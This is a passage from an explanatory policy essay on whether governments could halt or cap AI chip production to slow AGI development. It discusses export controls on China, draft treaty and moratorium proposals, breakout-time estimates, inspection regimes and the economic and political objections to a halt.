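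Nobody has tested those estimates on a large scale. The nearest precedent is YMTC, a Chinese memory maker. American toolmakers withdrew their engineers from its plant in October 2022, when the new rules made such help illegal. YMTC cut staff and slowed its expansion, but it kept making memory chips and later released more advanced ones. However, it had lost only part of its foreign support, and ASML's machines may be harder to maintain without the manufacturer.

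Opponents of a ban expect it to help Chinese toolmakers. Lithos Graphein, a pseudonymous lithography veteran, says in a Hindustan Times article on the new curbs that ASML's machines would probably pass to Aishengna. Aishengna could then hire ASML's local staff, take the machines apart and mine their data. Roger Dassen, ASML's chief financial officer, says a full servicing ban could cut the company's revenue by 14 to 15 percent. Sales in China also help pay for the research that keeps Western toolmakers ahead.

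CNAS replies that China has been trying to replace foreign chip technology for over a decade and will keep trying whatever Washington does. It argues that a servicing ban would slow the effort, because China has few top lithography engineers and would have to choose between having them repair old machines or develop new ones.

Bernstein estimates that Chinese suppliers' share of chipmaking-tool sales in China rose from under a tenth in 2021 to over a quarter in 2026. Critics and supporters of the controls can both cite this rise. It happened as the controls tightened, but China was already subsidising its toolmakers heavily, and nobody knows what the share would have been without controls. Perhaps both sides are right about different periods, with a ban reducing chip output for the first few years and then strengthening Chinese toolmakers. If so, a ban would suit someone who expects AGI soon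 much better than someone who wants to delay AGI for decades.

### From one country to the whole world

China got most of its AI compute by buying chips from Nvidia and stockpiling processors from TSMC. If every leading-edge fab closed, it could no longer get new chips either way, and smugglers could only move chips that already existed. In this respect a worldwide halt should work much better than controls on one country.

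However, closing only the fabs that use EUV would still let China make AI chips on DUV machines. Its output looks tiny beside Nvidia's but would be large if nobody else were making AI chips. At Huawei's 2026 target, Chinese fabs would produce 100,000 H100-equivalents in about eight weeks, enough to repeat Grok 4's training in two months. A halt would therefore also have to cover 7-nanometre production on DUV machines. That is awkward because China uses the same kind of machine to make about two-thirds of the world's 28-nanometre chips, which go into cars and household electronics.

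A halt that closed ASML might also make its knowledge easier to get. Even while the company was thriving and could pay its staff well, China recruited former ASML engineers with signing bonuses that started at $420,000. If ASML shut down, thousands more engineers would be looking for work, and its suppliers would have parts but no legitimate customers for them. Governments could buy up the parts and pay the engineers to stay at home, but they would have to plan for it.

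It is hard to guess how strongly states would want to evade a worldwide halt. China has been trying to catch up with rivals that kept moving ahead, and it would have less reason to hurry if they stopped too. But a state that secretly made new chips while everyone else complied would gain far more than China can gain today by narrowing the gap.

The spread of nuclear weapons is a partial comparison that also involves Dutch technology. In the 1970s the Pakistani scientist A.Q. Khan stole centrifuge blueprints from a Dutch laboratory and used them to launch his country's nuclear-weapons programme, then helped similar efforts in North Korea, Iran and Libya. Pakistan could enrich uranium within about a decade. An EUV machine is much harder to copy than a centrifuge, and a fab needs many other machines. But Pakistan was much poorer than China is now and had far fewer engineers.

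## Why do treaty proposals aim at the same chokepoints?

To enforce an agreement to halt AGI development, governments would need something that inspectors could find and count, and that could be withheld from violators. AI chips suit this better than anything else that goes into making AI because, according to Sastry and colleagues, computing power is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and its supply chain is concentrated. Their early 2024 paper did not call for a halt. Some of them worked at OpenAI, and they disagreed widely about which policies were desirable.

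### Why chips are easier to govern than ideas

Large clusters can be detected by the power they use. A few data centres might still escape notice underground or inside other industrial sites, and finding one doesn't reveal what its chips are doing.

Chips are excludable, meaning that whoever holds one can keep others from using it. An algorithm stops being excludable once somebody publishes it. In the 1970s the American government tried and failed to restrict access to RSA, an encryption method.

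Compute is quantifiable because inspectors can count chips and add up their speeds. They cannot measure researchers' talent this way, and even citation counts are a poor measure of it. Sastry and colleagues rate compute high on all four properties but rate algorithms low on detectability and excludability.

A government trying to close the fabs by force would rely mainly on detectability and concentration, because the plants would have to be possible to find and few in number. Quantifiability would hardly matter, since the target would be zero. Members of a treaty, though, would probably keep some chips, so they would need a limit that each side could check. They would also need excludability, because the threat of losing access to chips gives countries a reason to join and stay.

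Concentration also reduces the number of governments that have to agree to a treaty. AI chips are a small part of the industry. Sastry and colleagues estimate that in 2022 they made up less than 1 percent of high-end chips and about one in 400,000 chips of all kinds. Their share of the silicon was larger, because an H100 processor has about eight times the area of a phone processor, and that share has grown since. Still, a treaty could in principle stop the production of AI chips while leaving nearly all other chip production alone.

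### MIRI's draft agreement

The draft treaty that Scher and colleagues published in November 2025 relies on all four properties. The United States and China would lead a coalition of states and make up its Executive Council, which could add members later. A technical body would organise inspections, and either country could veto its decisions. Member states would promise not to develop superintelligence, defined as an AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity.

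The draft would ban training runs above $10^{24}$ FLOP and set a second threshold at $10^{22}$ FLOP. Runs between the two would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and smaller runs would need no permission. Sixteen H100s could reach the lower threshold in about a week. Scher and colleagues would also cap further training of existing models at $10^{23}$ FLOP, since many of those models are already public and nobody can recall them.

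Members would have to move every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents into monitored facilities within 120 days. This deadline looks too optimistic even by the estimates of Scher and colleagues. They expect to register clusters of 10,000 or more on the first day, 1,000 by day ten and 100 by day 100, but clusters of 16 would take until the second year.

Under Article VI of the draft, inspectors would follow each AI chip from the processor fab and the memory plant through testing, packaging and assembly, until it was installed in a declared facility. Any plant whose output they could not track would have to stop making AI chips until they could. Since either superpower can veto the technical body's decisions, China could apparently keep a TSMC plant from making AI chips by refusing to accept the monitoring there, and the United States could do the same to SMIC.

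The rules are stricter for chipmaking equipment than for chips. Members could normally sell each other AI chips, as long as the technical body tracked them. Every sale of chipmaking machines would need the consent of the whole Executive Council, which would consider whether the buyer might divert them or leave the agreement. Scher and colleagues explain that an AI chip is useful for only a few years, while a machine can produce chips for many. They especially worry that a country might join, build a chip industry and then withdraw.

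Non-members would normally get neither chips nor machines. They would even need authorisation to buy ordinary processors made on a 28-nanometre process or better, a category that includes many of the chips in cars.

The Executive Council could also limit how many AI chips the world makes in a year, allowing for replacement of old chips and a modest expansion. If 10 to 20 percent of the 52 million H100-equivalents projected for the end of 2026 needed replacing each year, replacements would total 5 to 10 million. The industry is on course to add about 32 million in 2026, so a cap that covered only replacements would cut output by at least two-thirds.

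A cap on AI chip output doesn't remove the capacity to make more. A fab held to a third of its former output could use the rest of its lines for phone chips, then switch them back to AI chips if its government broke the agreement. Over time the cap would discourage companies from building new fabs, which is part of its purpose, but existing fabs would remain.

Scher and colleagues would also restrict research into better AI chips and better ways of making them. More efficient chips use less electricity for the same work, so a cluster of them would be easier to hide. New manufacturing methods could weaken the chokepoints that let inspectors track production.

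### Inspectors, vetoes and Taiwan

Scher and colleagues cite arms-control precedents for most of these measures. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, American and Soviet inspectors could watch the gates of certain former missile plants for thirteen years. They could weigh the larger vehicles that left and sometimes x-ray them. AI chips are much easier than missiles to hide in a car, so inspectors would have to go inside chip plants to count them. The treaty's inspectors could not enter the plants they watched, so companies like TSMC would be accepting more intrusion than the missile makers did.

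Taiwan is a particular difficulty because it makes most of the world's AI chips and China does not recognise it as a state. Scher and colleagues suggest copying an arrangement from nuclear policy. Taiwan is outside the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty but considers itself bound by the treaty's principles, and it admits inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency under a three-way agreement with the agency and the United States. American inspectors alone would not satisfy China, so a similar agreement on chips would have to give Chinese inspectors confidence in what TSMC's plants were making, and Taiwan might object to letting them in.

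A member that suspects a hidden site can request a surprise "challenge inspection", and the country concerned must open the site within 24 hours once the Executive Council agrees. But the Council decides by consensus, and its first members would be the United States and China, so each could block inspections on its own territory. These are the two countries whose hidden projects would matter most. Scher and colleagues partly compensate for this by having both countries verify compliance independently through their own intelligence services.

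### The Chip Production Moratorium

In July 2025, Barnett and colleagues outlined a simpler plan, the Chip Production Moratorium, under which the world would stop making new AI chips. They expected AI compute to grow tenfold in two years and a hundredfold by 2030, so the hardware needed for dangerous AI might not exist yet, and stopping the fabs in time would prevent it from being built.

The plan's main attraction is that inspectors would not have to trace chips to their owners or work out what the chips were computing. Rival states could use satellite images and electricity data to check for themselves that the plants were idle. Barnett and colleagues see no technical obstacle to verifying that a fab has shut down or to spotting the construction of a new one. They consider many of the measures that other plans need, such as controls built into the chips, far from ready.

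But verification is this easy only if a plant closes completely, since inspectors would otherwise have to go inside to see which chips it was making. Governments would have to choose between an expensive halt that is easy to check and a cheaper one that is harder to check. Barnett and colleagues leave this choice open. They would pause "new AI compute" but describe a check that covers all new cutting-edge chips.

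Barnett and colleagues write that one state might impose the moratorium alone as a last resort. They expect this possibility to encourage rivals to agree instead. They don't describe what that state would do or how others would respond.

Their claim that a moratorium could delay dangerous AI by decades, even without controls on existing chips or research, depended on how soon it began. The cost of waiting is easy to estimate. Tenfold growth in two years is about 3.2-fold a year. If better methods also cut the compute that AGI needs by a factor of 3 each year, then a year's wait narrows the gap between the two by a factor of

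$$3.2 \times 3 \approx 9.6.$$

After a halt, algorithmic progress alone would take about two years to narrow the gap that much. So each year governments wait brings forward the date when existing chips become sufficient by about a year.

The claim about decades fits poorly with the same researchers' later case for tracking down old chips and restricting research. That case applies at least as strongly to a plan that does neither. The claim could still hold if AGI needs vastly more compute than the world has, or if research slows sharply without new hardware, but Scher and colleagues were unwilling to rely on either possibility.

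Last-minute Wake-up, another plan in the same paper by Barnett and colleagues, assumes that leaders act only after AI has become very advanced and caused serious harm. Governments would then shut off or monitor existing chips, strictly limit training and ban some algorithmic research.

### Breakout time

Scher and colleagues define breakout time as the time between a group starting to try to build a superintelligence and its success. The longer it is, the more time other states have to notice and respond. Leaving out the time needed for research, it is roughly

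$$B = T_{\text{production}} + T_{\text{chips}} + T_{\text{training}}$$

where the three terms are the time needed to restore chip production, to make and install the chips, and to train the system. A term drops to zero if the group already has what that step would provide.

Suppose the forbidden system needs $10^{28}$ FLOP, about 20 times as much as Grok 4, and the country trains it on a million H100-equivalents. Training would take about four months at $10^{15}$ operations a second per chip. The table uses the earlier estimates for rebuilding lost fabs and toolmakers, and its times for making and installing chips are guesses.

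| What the country still has | Restoring production | Making and installing chips | Training | Breakout time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and working fabs, as in the draft agreement | None | None | 4 months | 4 months |
| Chips but only idle fabs, as in the moratorium | None | None | 4 months | 4 months |
| Working fabs but no chips | None | 6 to 12 months | 4 months | 10 to 16 months |
| Neither chips nor fabs, but toolmakers still at work | 3 to 4 years | 6 to 12 months | 4 months | 4 to 5 years |
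| No chips, fabs or toolmakers | 6 to 15 years | 6 to 12 months | 4 months | 7 to 16 years |

Closing the fabs adds nothing to breakout time in this example, because the country can use the chips it already has. But if the forbidden system needed $10^{30}$ FLOP, a million chips would take about 32 years, so the country would have to get many millions more and the condition of its fabs would matter a great deal.

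The last row fits an estimate by Scher and colleagues that a country might need "a decade or more" to build the necessary infrastructure if governments decommissioned both the existing chips and the supply chain. They decided against decommissioning both because the world would lose the benefits of AI chips, and because they think monitoring can prevent a breakout even if the chips remain.

Their plan therefore depends on reacting quickly. A cluster of 100,000 H100s could pass the $10^{24}$ FLOP limit in under three hours, but the draft gives a member five days to explain suspicious activity. In that time the cluster could do about $4 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, which is more than 40 times the limit but less than a tenth of the compute used to train Grok 4. The low limit gives other members some time to respond, provided that dangerous systems need much more compute than the limit. Inspectors stationed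 in the data centre should also notice a forbidden run long before the five days are up.

Leaving the agreement openly would be slower. A member would have to give a year's notice and, during that year, hand over or disable its large clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment under supervision. For the United States, that would mean giving up the machines in Intel's and TSMC's American plants. It is hard to imagine a superpower complying after deciding that the agreement threatened its vital interests. North Korea left the NPT and built nuclear weapons despite the sanctions that followed.

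Scher and colleagues mention other ways to make withdrawal harder that their draft leaves out. The United States and China could each install switches that could permanently disable the other's clusters. New chips could require regular approval from several countries to keep working. Members could also put their main data centres in third countries, which could confiscate or destroy them if the owner withdrew. These measures would lengthen breakout time without closing any fabs, but Scher and colleagues judge that chips with the necessary security are still years away.

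Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which Scher and colleagues cite as a precedent for numerical limits, the naval powers scrapped dozens of warships but kept their shipyards. Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would withdraw and was free of the limits by the end of 1936. It then took about four years to build the battleship *Yamato*, which gave Japan's rivals time to build ships of their own. A country that still had working AI chips, by contrast, could break an AI treaty in months.

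### Other calls for a halt

Others besides the researchers at MIRI want to use the chip supply chain this way, though few others have worked out a plan for halting production. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, an online resource for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, calls stopping the production of new AI chips "simple" and states that monitoring a few key suppliers would prevent secret replacements. A technologically advanced country would probably need more than a decade to copy the whole supply chain.

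The page also covers existing chips and algorithms, so it is closer to the November agreement than to the July moratorium. It presents its proposals as first-draft ideas and disclaims expertise in international law. "Simple" seems fair for the engineering, since a closed plant makes no chips, but it leaves out the work of getting the host governments to agree.

The page also discusses a data centre hidden inside a mountain and powered by diesel generators. It estimates that 10,000 advanced AI chips would need about one tanker truck of fuel a day, and 200,000 would need twenty. The true figures are probably about twice as high, because the servers and cooling together use about as much power as the chips. Deliveries on that scale would be easy to notice over a training run of several months.

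PauseAI sees the same concentrated suppliers as a way to enforce an international pause. *What if we stopped making GPUs for a bit?* imagines an informal agreement among the heads of chip companies, which would be quicker to set up than a treaty but as fragile as any other voluntary halt by suppliers.

Other proposals would control how people use chips without stopping their manufacture. Barnett and colleagues summarise two of them. *A Narrow Path* (Miotti and colleagues, 2024) would forbid superintelligence for two decades and require licences based on the compute involved. Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2025) would enforce limits on compute through hardware features. Both would work better if few companies made the chips, because governments could then require those features at the factory.

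A statement in late 2025, signed by tens of thousands of researchers, public figures and others, called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. The statement does not mention chips, and its signers may not support closing fabs to enforce the ban, so its popularity is weak evidence of support for halting chip production.

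### The case against

The most obvious objection is that fewer chips would mean less of everything AI chips are used for. Scher and colleagues accept that their agreement would give up useful AI capabilities and the American lead in AI, and would impose costs on industry and financial markets. They would let people keep using existing AI systems and making some chips, partly to reduce this harm. The moratorium would do more harm, because hospitals and businesses that wanted more computing power would have to compete for a fixed supply. Whether the harm is worth accepting depends mostly on how likely one thinks a catastrophe is. Scher and colleagues consider a 10 percent chance of extinction intolerable, while someone who puts the chance at one in ten thousand could reasonably object.

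Sastry and colleagues discuss a yearly quota on AI chips and find several problems with it. Prices would rise, which would hurt people who can barely afford compute now. Chipmakers would probably lose profits and might lobby against the quota for as long as it lasted. They would also build fewer fabs, so new capacity could take several years to arrive if governments changed their minds. For Scher and colleagues, this delay is an advantage because it lengthens breakout time.

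A less damaging alternative in the same paper is a "compute reserve", in which governments would buy most or all of the leading AI chips at market prices, then release or rent them out at whatever pace seemed safe. Chipmakers would have less reason to oppose the plan because they would keep their income. At Nvidia's 2025 prices of about $17,000 per H100-equivalent, buying the 32 million expected in 2026 would cost more than $500 billion, though governments could recover some of it in rent. But a reserve would do little to prevent a breakout, since the fabs would keep running and a government that quit would already have a large stock of chips.

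Sastry and colleagues are also wary of letting officials set the pace of a technical field, a power that societies rarely give to anyone. Officials could misuse it, or companies could capture it to keep out competitors. Sastry and colleagues would therefore impose controls in advance only for harms too large for anyone to pay for afterwards. People who fear extinction can accept that rule and still favour a halt, so it doesn't settle the disagreement.

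A halt would also give countries a reason to build their own supply chains. Sastry and colleagues raise this problem for restrictions on access to chips, and the controls on China have had some of that effect. Under the MIRI draft, non-members would face the same pressure, but they could get chips by joining. A moratorium could not offer that incentive, because there would be no new chips for anyone. But countries would also have less reason to catch up if nobody else was advancing. Which effect would be stronger probably depends on how many countries believed the halt would last.

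The treaty's supporters most readily accept the objection that political will is lacking. Scher and colleagues write that in mid-2025 neither the United States nor China was worried enough to stop AI development. They hope this will change as leaders learn more about the risks, and they propose building up to the agreement in stages, starting with joint declarations, information sharing and chip tracking, and adding limits later. This seems sensible, since a record of where chips are would be useful even without a treaty. However, these first steps would not slow AI progress, and the number of chips would keep growing while the governments built trust.

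In 2026, most government action on chip production concerned where chips are made. The MATCH Act would deny China chipmaking machines and repairs, but it would not limit production in Taiwan, South Korea or the United States. ASML was planning to make more EUV machines, and Western governments were still encouraging companies to build fabs in their countries. Scher and colleagues would prefer advanced chipmaking to stay within a small group of countries, because each additional country would make an agreement harder to reach and verify.
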